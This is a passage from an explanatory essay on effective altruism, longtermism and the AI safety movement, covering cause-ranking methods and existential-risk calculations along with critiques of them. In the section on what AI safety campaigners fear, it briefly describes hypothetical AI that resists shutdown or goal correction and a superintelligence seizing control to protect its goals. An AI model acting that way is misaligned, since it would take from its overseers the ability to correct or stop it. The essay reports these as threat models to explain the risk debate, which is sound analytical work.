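# Effective altruism, longtermism and the widening of the AI safety movement

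## Effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk in brief

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. It got its name in 2011, and most of its early members cared mainly about poverty and disease. Many later adopted longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and this led them to worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or ruin its prospects. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent such a catastrophe. It only partly overlaps with EA, because some of its founders worried about AI before EA existed and some people who share that worry today never joined EA. Since 2022, parts of the AI safety movement have looked for allies well outside both movements, especially among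 artists, writers, performers and copyright owners.

### From a shallow pond to a movement

In November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay on what people in rich countries owed them. The essay, reprinted in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, rests on the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. (In later retellings, the rescuer ruins a suit or a pair of expensive shoes.) Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. He thought the number of other people who could help made no difference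 either. He rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 if £5 from everyone would be enough for the relief fund, because not everyone gives £5.

On this view, much of what people call charity is a duty. Singer knew how demanding this was, and wrote that even a weaker version of the principle would fundamentally change our lives if we acted on it. The people who built effective altruism kept the principle but made it much less demanding. Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge 10% of their income and counts 11,189 who have, warns that taking the pond example too literally can lead to guilt and inaction.

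Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can at Oxford after calculating how much good he could do by donating. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the movement's account of itself on its main discussion site, he worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, so a professor who kept living like a student could pay for some 42,000 cures over a career. He launched the organisation in November 2009 with the philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, and 64 people joined in the first year. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two groups needed a shared legal entity to hire staff, so 17 members voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". They had not meant the Centre to have a public presence, but the phrase "effective altruism" caught on.

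Singer argued for a duty to give, but the habit of comparing good causes came largely from elsewhere. Development economists had been running randomised trials of aid programmes since the 1990s, and in 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, set up GiveWell because they could find so little good data on what charities achieved. In 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a student feature of April 2026, the president of a university EA club uses a favourite example of such comparisons, telling newcomers that training one guide dog cost about $40,000 in 2013, while surgery for trachoma, an eye disease, cost under $20. The same money could therefore help one blind American or spare 2,000 people from blindness. These are round numbers used for recruiting, but even a gap a tenth as wide would support the argument for comparing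 causes.

### How the movement ranks causes

Comparing charities leads on to comparing whole problems. The usual test for this has three parts: scale, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky developed it around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's article on the framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the parts roughly as follows (it says "solvability" for tractability):

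- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so neglected fields tend to have better ones left. It also reflects how much a given sum adds to a field's resources. A million dollars is negligible in global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, but it noticeably increases the effort against factory farming, which receives under $100 million.

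Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times the effect, and adds the scores. In an invented example, solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 1% (14 points for scale), 100 people work on it with $10 million a year (8 points), and doubling that effort would solve 1% of it (4 points), for a total of 26. The 100 new workers would together remove 1% of that 1%, so each would lower the risk by 0.0001%. 80,000 Hours advises against relying on absolute numbers like this one and uses the scores to compare problems.

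The method uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem therefore counts the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it, which favours efforts that are unlikely to succeed but would have enormous benefits if they did. The method has known weaknesses. Narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so "malaria" outscores "global health". Neglect is a reason to favour a cause only if other people neglect it for bad reasons. Tractability is usually the hardest part to score because it requires a forecast.

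The result also depends heavily on how different kinds of good are weighed against each other. In the 80,000 Hours table, cutting extinction risk by 0.1% scores the same as curing cancer, and cutting it by 1% scores the same as eliminating extreme poverty. The organisation acknowledges that it takes a longtermist view of scale, and that these trade-offs are extremely uncertain and sensitive to a person's values. Someone who gives less weight to future generations can apply the same test and conclude that malaria is the higher priority. The test favours AI only with a further premise, either about how much the far future matters or about how near and how likely the danger is.

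### Longtermism, existential risk and an older worry

Singer had argued that distance in space makes no moral difference, and longtermists say much the same about distance in time. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017, as The Conversation's *Longtermism* recounts. His first definition was closer to what is now called strong longtermism, which makes the long-term future the first priority in the most important decisions. He later used the word for the milder claim that the long-term future is one key priority, partly because he expected most people to find that claim attractive. Not every effective altruist accepted longtermism. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who was gripped by Singer's essay at 18, told 34th Street Magazine that extinction risks rightly get more attention than they used to, but that he sees strong arguments for improving existing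 people's lives over creating new people.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as a threat that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because of the second condition, a permanent global tyranny could qualify even if nobody died of it, while a world war fought with conventional weapons would not, because humanity could eventually recover.

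A paper by Nick Bostrom, published nine years before the vote on the name "effective altruism", listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the ways the world might end. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom ranked the sudden routes to extinction by rough probability and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. He said the ranking was a basis for discussion.

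Eliezer Yudkowsky had started even earlier, with the opposite aim. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that making such a system share human values would be a serious problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. The "rationality community", whose members shared an interest in careful reasoning and a fear of AI, grew around Yudkowsky and the group blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. At Oxford, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute claims a part in originating the ideas of existential risk, longtermism,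 AI alignment and effective altruism. This is the institute's own assessment and may be generous, but the EA Forum also credits Bostrom's work, including a 2003 paper on the value of humanity's possible future in space, with drawing many effective altruists towards existential risks.

Effective altruists and AI safety researchers mixed early. Ord, MacAskill and several later AI safety researchers had posted on the same utilitarian web forum, and the first EA Summit in 2013 brought staff of GiveWell and MIRI together for a week. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In that year's survey of the EA movement, where respondents could choose several causes, 71% supported work on global poverty, the most popular cause, but 54% already supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By 2019, 22% said they had switched their main priority to the long-term future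 or existential risk since joining. The turn to AI therefore built on an interest that about half the surveyed members already had in 2014.

### What AI safety campaigners fear

The central fear is that companies will build a system much more capable than people, that it will pursue goals nobody intended, and that by then nobody will be able to correct it. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In a later version of his, the system makes paperclips. Another common comparison is with builders who have nothing against ants but flatten an anthill to put up a skyscraper.

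The trouble in all these stories starts with the goal the AI system is given, not with malice. People can put only part of what they want into words, and they leave out the rest because another person would take it for granted. The control problem, or alignment problem, is researchers' name for the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what we want. Correcting a system can also be hard. A system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if somebody switches it off or rewrites the goal, so a capable enough system would have a reason to prevent both. Some campaigners add that AI systems may soon train their own successors and pass on their faults faster than people can find them. Many also worry about misuse, such as terrorists using a model to help them make a biological weapon.

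Even people who accept this reasoning disagree about how much alarm it justifies. MIRI is among the most alarmed. It calls extinction the default outcome and says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

### How AI ethics differs

AI ethics is the research and advocacy tradition centred on present harms of AI, such as bias, exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power. A typical example is an automated system that wrongly scores someone poorly for a job or loan, or wrongly flags them in a police file. The tradition grew out of work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. Its researchers and advocates tend to trace these harms to society, with AI reflecting and amplifying existing prejudices.

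In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the popular picture of two hostile camps is a caricature. They describe differences in both predictions and values. People in AI safety generally think that somebody will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in AI ethics think this is negligibly likely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. This leads them to disagree about urgency, money and regulation. They would still have different priorities if they agreed on the probability, because AI safety research mostly reflects utilitarian values and counts the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to the people who carry the heaviest burdens now.

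The vocabulary itself causes offence. Using "safety" only for extinction risk suggests that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the person it singles out. The label "long-term" flatters people who apply it to themselves, and it may also be inaccurate, since a loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade. Yet the AI safety and AI ethics traditions agree on a lot. Both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation, and fear that flaws in today's systems will be hard to reverse. Their dispute became widely visible in March 2023, when AI ethics researchers were among the critics of an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

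### What artists and rights holders object to

Rights holders are the authors, performers, publishers, record labels and others who own copyright or a related right. Their best-known complaint is about how generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video on request) is trained. Developers copy vast quantities of books, images and recordings, much of it from the web, and adjust a model until it captures the patterns in them. Many of the people who made those works did not consent and were not credited or paid.

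Imitation is a separate complaint. A model trained on an illustrator's portfolio can produce pictures in her style, and a voice-cloning tool can produce a recording that sounds like an actor who never made it. Copyright generally protects particular works but not style, so performers often have to rely on laws about a person's likeness and voice, which vary from place to place. Creators also lose work when clients who would have paid for a drawing, a translation or a voice-over use AI output instead. Licensing fees could resolve the complaint about training but not this one, because a model trained only on licensed work still competes with the people who created that work.

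Such a model could also still escape human control, which is why the artists' cause and the AI safety cause are logically independent. But they share an opponent, and sometimes a demand. An alliance of groups that back the same demand for different reasons is called a big-tent coalition. It usually belongs to the outside game, campaigners' term for public pressure on companies and officials, as opposed to the inside game of private access to them. Public pressure depends on salience, which is how important an issue is to people compared with others, not what they think about it. A voter may favour strict rules on AI but never vote with them in mind. Public pressure also invites the charge of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organised and paid for from above as a spontaneous popular one. It therefore matters a good deal whether rights holders started a given campaign themselves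 or an AI safety group started or funded it.

### Turning points

The EA Forum gives most of the dates up to 2022.

- 2003: Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste", on the cost of delaying humanity's spread into space.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld set up GiveWell.
- November 2009: Ord, MacAskill and Young launch Giving What We Can.
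- 2011: 80,000 Hours starts work, and a vote produces the name "effective altruism".
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears.
- 2017: MacAskill coins "longtermism".
- 2020: Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.
- August 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*.
- November 2022: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI.
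- 2023: the Center for AI Safety issues its Statement on AI Risk.
- April 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute closes after 19 years, citing "administrative headwinds" at Oxford, as Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, relates.
- By April 2026: Open Philanthropy, a major EA funder, has renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

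## The longtermist case for working on AI risk

The effective altruists' test for comparing causes favours AI only with a further premise, and for longtermists that premise concerns the size of the future. Their argument has five steps:

1. People who will live in the future count as much as people alive today.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. Some actions open to us now would change their prospects lastingly.
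4. Influencing how advanced AI turns out is among the most powerful of those actions.
5. Work that makes an AI catastrophe even slightly less likely therefore has very high expected value.

Most people think future people count for something. Few would think it fine to bury waste that will poison a town in 300 years. But the longtermist argument needs future lives to count in full, however late they come. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, admit that it fails if we discount later welfare at even a modest annual rate, because the discounts compound. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about a twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. They say that almost all moral philosophers and many economists reject such discounting, although only 38% of the economists in the survey they cite agreed.

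Their paper also defines strong longtermism precisely, as the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future here starts about 100 years after the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a donor spends money to do good, and which career a person chooses.

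### How large the future could be

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³ (ten trillion) and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss rises to 10²⁹ lives a second.

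Bostrom nonetheless concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, reducing the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

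Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that human extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that left some survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since the survivors could have descendants for another billion years. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

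Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned Parfit's thought into a sum. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can support a billion people at a time. At about a century per life, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). The gain from making extinction less likely is then:

expected gain = cut in extinction probability × value of the future

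Bostrom took a cut of one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

By Bostrom's conservative estimate, which leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers, a reduction in risk too small to detect would be worth 100 million lives. Including them raised his estimate of possible future lives to 10⁵². He then supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone cut the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He put the gain at 10²⁰ lives, but his own inputs give 10³⁰. This ten-billion-fold error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a reason to be uneasy about such calculations.

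The smaller sum is also flawed, because it counts the whole billion years that might follow as the benefit of preventing one disaster, as if no later disaster could cut them short. The table keeps Bostrom's population and his 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk, and varies only how long humanity can expect to last.

| If humanity gets through this century, it... | Expected lives | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
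| lasts a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |
| lasts a million years, like many mammal species | 10¹³ | 100,000 lives |
| lasts 10,000 years | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every century | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| faces a 20% risk of extinction every century | 5 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |

Saving fifty lives is well worth doing if it costs little. But at that level the total no longer far outweighs the good that could be done in every other way, so work on AI risk has to be weighed against work on malaria like any other cause.

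### Why AI comes out on top

The longtermist argument works only if our actions now can affect the far future, however large that future may be. Most effects fade, and a donation that helps a village today may make no predictable difference to anyone in the year 5000. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, but AI could produce others. A superintelligence might take control to protect its goals, or an authoritarian government might use one to crush all opposition and then hand power to a successor system with the ruler's ideology built in. Such a system could copy itself indefinitely and watch everyone, so its rule might last as long as civilisation. If we can improve the odds of reaching a good persistent state rather than a bad one, the effect does not fade.

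The best-known estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) at 1 in 10. His figure for climate change is 1 in 1,000, and for an asteroid 1 in a million. AI therefore accounts for more than half of the total risk. Ord did not derive these numbers from a model. He warned readers, in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes, that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude" and are not precise. The essay *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes even the orders of magnitude, arguing that AI and engineered pandemics are nowhere near as dangerous as Ord thinks.

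Greaves and MacAskill use a much lower figure, a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. They guess that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce this risk by at least 1% in relative terms, which is an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000, or one in a trillion for each $100. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent in value, they expect $100 spent on AI risk to save under three estimates of how many people will live in the future.

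| Spending on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate, in which humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending the same amount on bednets, by a factor of 4,000. But the AI figure also has the least evidence behind it. NASA has data on the cost and sky coverage of its asteroid survey, while Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence of what AI safety spending achieves.

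The case depends mostly on that guess, and surprisingly little on the size of the future. If $100 cuts the risk by one in a trillion, spending on AI safety matches spending on bednets once there are 25 billion lives to come, which is less than three centuries' worth at ten billion lives a century. If the guess is too optimistic by a factor of a million, even 10¹⁴ future lives are not enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider a similar case, in which there are 10¹⁴ future lives, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Spending $100 then saves only 0.001 lives. They call these assumptions unreasonable but concede that this is contentious.

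Their comparison also reflects the funding of 2021, when they wrote that only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus and that it spent under $30 million a year. They called this neglect crucial to their argument and were not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if society already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their calculations. Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk this century is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the higher the risk is, the harder it is to defend the claim of astronomical value.

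His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, it equals only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it equals nearly a thousand. Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*, and getting through is worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century. So:

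gain = (*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we save is shorter by the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, which is half a century of human life. Removing this century's risk completely is worth one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

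Longtermists can object that later centuries may be better or more populous than ours. Thorstad therefore also considers value that grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is a hundred times as valuable as this one. A 10% reduction in this century's risk is then worth nearly 50,000 of our centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. He also considers cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which, starting from 20%, is worth five-ninths of a century.

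The case for reducing the risk is much stronger if the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations go through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160, and it could be worth much more if the value of each century grows over time. But the period of danger has to be short. With twenty dangerous centuries instead of two, and a later risk of 0.1%, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she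 will almost certainly die whatever she does and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Bostrom suggests the risk could fall this far because self-sustaining space colonies would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet, and because a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous inventions left to make. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible society spends more on safety. Thorstad answers that the hope for wisdom lacks detail, and that Aschenbrenner models consumption as the source of risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting common errors in these calculations brings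 the value of the work far below the leading estimates.

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might manage all the other risks and so end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it largely unexamined, because it depends on questions about AI too large for one paper. It is the obvious reply for people who work on AI safety, and it would make AI more important than other risks. For this reply to work, AI would have to reduce the risk of extinction to a fraction of a percent per century and keep it there for a very long time, and nobody has evidence that it would.

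### Tiny chances of enormous gains

An effort that cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, the figure in Bostrom's example, has a 99.999999% chance of changing nothing. Many people feel that something has gone wrong when they are expected to act on a calculation like this. In a sharper example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if it always lets a big enough prize outweigh a near-certain loss.

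Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject. Most people would trade a large, certain benefit for an enormously larger one that is very slightly less likely. If they repeat this kind of trade enough times, they end up with only a tiny chance of something gigantic. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse to accept even slightly lower odds, however large the prize, or else deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that refusing such a trade leads to extreme caution and other implausible results.

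Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the relevant chances are not so small. People wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles. A society that spends $1 billion to cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is acting on a larger probability than that. The reply is weaker for individuals, because on the same figures a $10,000 donation changes the probability by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill lean towards thinking that our intuitions about such tiny numbers are unreliable, but they count fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. The case depends much less on tiny probabilities for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is as likely as Ord does and that society could substantially reduce the risk. Such a person faces Thorstad's objection instead, unless the high risk is temporary.

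### Not knowing what will help

Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help people living now might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. They probably would not have thought to speed up science. Our ideas about the year 3000 may be just as mistaken, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

Greaves and MacAskill think that one form of uncertainty about long-term effects doesn't undermine longtermism. Even a shopping trip affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born centuries later, but we have no reason to expect those effects to be better if we go than if we stay at home, so they cancel out in expectation. Funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to assume that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

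Yet this work can backfire. Someone who donated to Yudkowsky's institute in 2000 for the sake of future generations was funding an effort to speed up a technology that the institute would soon warn against. Greaves herself coined the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might make AI products more useful and speed up the race to build them.

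Some philosophers think that in such cases we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If AI safety beats bednets at one end of the range and loses to them at the other, neither is definitely the better choice. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is that wide. They add that deep uncertainty would be a reason to fund research into what helps, or to invest money now and spend it when we know more. This is a good defence of strong longtermism but a poor defence of AI safety work, since it could equally justify saving the money. Whether people can predict and control the far future is still disputed, and is one of the main topics of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Thorstad and Jacob Barrett that includes both supporters and critics.

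### People who may never exist

Bostrom's sum counts a life that never begins as a loss, but many people disagree. On what philosophers call person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never being born. Extinction is still terrible on such a view because of what it does to people who are alive when it happens, but the absence of the 10¹⁶ future lives does not make it worse.

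Bostrom considered in 2003 how a person-affecting utilitarian should weigh extinction. If living people have no real chance of benefiting from space colonization, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. That puts extinction in the same broad range as poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. If living people might survive long enough to benefit, the utilitarian also has a reason to want technology developed sooner, before those people die of old age, so safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed.

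Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from an asteroid. In their scenarios, a superintelligence or a dictator rules over an enormous population, which may include conscious machines, and the question is whether those lives go well or badly. People who see no value in creating extra lives can still care about that. The reply works against some person-affecting views but not all. On the narrowest versions, we cannot compare two futures that contain different people, and almost anything we do about AI will change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill reject those versions as implausible because climate policy also changes who is born, and hardly anyone thinks this frees governments from a duty to limit the damage from climate change.

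Their reply, however, covers only futures in which someone exists to suffer or flourish. Many AI safety campaigners fear that AI will kill everyone, and if it leaves no conscious beings behind, the person-affecting objection applies in full. A campaigner who holds a person-affecting view would have to argue from the danger to people now alive.

### What ranks below extinction

Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from all this, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The two world wars and the Spanish flu were not existential catastrophes, since humanity recovered from all of them, and they scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. Bostrom suggests that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk could be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. By that reasoning, reducing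 existential risk can also take priority over the harms that artists and writers say AI is doing to them. An illustrator who loses her commissions and a country whose publishers go out of business have both suffered real harm, but people can retrain as illustrators and start new publishing houses, while humanity could not recover from extinction.

Culture does have a place in the argument. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes its artistic and cultural traditions. Extinction would end all of them at once. Drastic and permanent damage to culture could also count as an existential catastrophe in its own right, though a slump in the market for illustration would not. Bostrom even imagines a rich and technically brilliant civilisation of machines with no consciousness, where nobody is there to enjoy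 any of it.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that bednets do a great deal of good, but say that the best long-term projects do far more. Critics sometimes overlook this comparison. *Against longtermism*, a 2020 blog post, presents strong longtermism as the view that we should ignore the short-term effects of our actions. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their argument justifies atrocities, and they apply it mainly to the money and working life that someone has already decided to devote to doing good. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) note that the standard case concerns only a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

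The choice of what to campaign about is one of the decisions that the longtermist argument most clearly covers. A longtermist can think it unfair that a company trained a model on an illustrator's work without paying her, and can say so. But the argument gives him no reason to spend his campaigning time on her complaint unless doing so also makes a catastrophe less likely.

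## The case that does not depend on the far future

If AI could kill everyone within a few decades, it could kill people alive now, along with their children and friends. People don't need a theory about the far future to want to prevent that. In early 2022, two writers close to effective altruism urged the movement to start from this simpler argument.

Neel Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and was working on safety when he wrote *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (Nanda, 2022). (“X-risk” is short for existential risk.) He complained that introductions to effective altruism dwelt on disputed moral philosophy that newcomers didn't need. He thought either of two claims would usually be enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own figure for AI was 10–20%. He argued that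 evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers can probably do better, and we might then depend on the goodwill of AI systems as gorillas depend on ours. Nanda called these claims weird and said newcomers were right to doubt them. He kept the list short for that reason, since a listener may give up at any extra premise.

Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made the point more bluntly in *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”* (2022), telling readers under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would nearly always do the same things, because both want humanity to survive the next hundred years.

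### What it costs to save a life

A danger can be real and still be a poor use of a donor's money. To compare AI safety with global health, suppose that the chance of AI killing everyone is 1%, Nanda's minimum, and that $1 billion of careful spending removes a hundredth of that risk, which is Greaves and MacAskill's guess. The risk then falls by 0.01 percentage points:

8.2 billion people × 0.0001 = 820,000 expected lives

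$1 billion ÷ 820,000 = about $1,220 per life

Alexander estimated in 2022 that $30 million given to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends would save 7,000 lives, or about $4,300 per life. At that price, AI safety is about 3.5 times as cost-effective. The table keeps the same guess about what $1 billion achieves and varies the risk.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
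|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord's figure for an AI catastrophe) | 8.2 million | $122 |
| 1% (Nanda's minimum) | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 0.28% | 230,000 | $4,300 |
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's figure) | 82,000 | $12,200 |

The case fails if the risk is below about 0.28%, or 1 in 350. It also fails at a risk of 1% if $1 billion removes less than 0.28% of that risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the charity wins by almost three to one when only people alive today count, so their argument depends on counting future generations. The comparison also slightly favours AI safety, because malaria charities mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person. If a child gains 60 years and everyone else 40, AI safety's advantage at a 1% risk falls from 3.5 times to 2.3. A lead that small means little because nobody has good evidence of what $1 billion of safety work achieves.

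Governments can use a much easier test, because they don't have to find the cheapest life in the world to save. According to the notes to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, US agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen. At that rate, the death of all Americans would be a $1,300 trillion loss. Cutting its probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $130 billion to the United States alone, and spending $1 billion would be justified even if it cut the probability by only one in a million.

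Shulman reasons similarly about asteroids. 80,000 Hours quotes him as expecting an impact on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs about once in a million centuries. He also values civilisation at more than a year of GDP, according to the same source. If world output is roughly $100 trillion a year, preventing such impacts is worth at least $100 million a century.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments should rely on this sort of cost-benefit analysis. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would also justify imposing extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. The common-sense case is therefore strongest when campaigners ask a government to act, and much less decisive for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria.

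### How long AI should wait

The two arguments differ most over delay. In 2003, Bostrom argued that removing one percentage point of risk would justify waiting 10 million years, which makes sense only if all future lives count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile if only people alive today count.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that did what we wanted would cure ageing. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching the system kills everyone with probability *x*. Compared with never launching it, launching it now raises life expectancy if:

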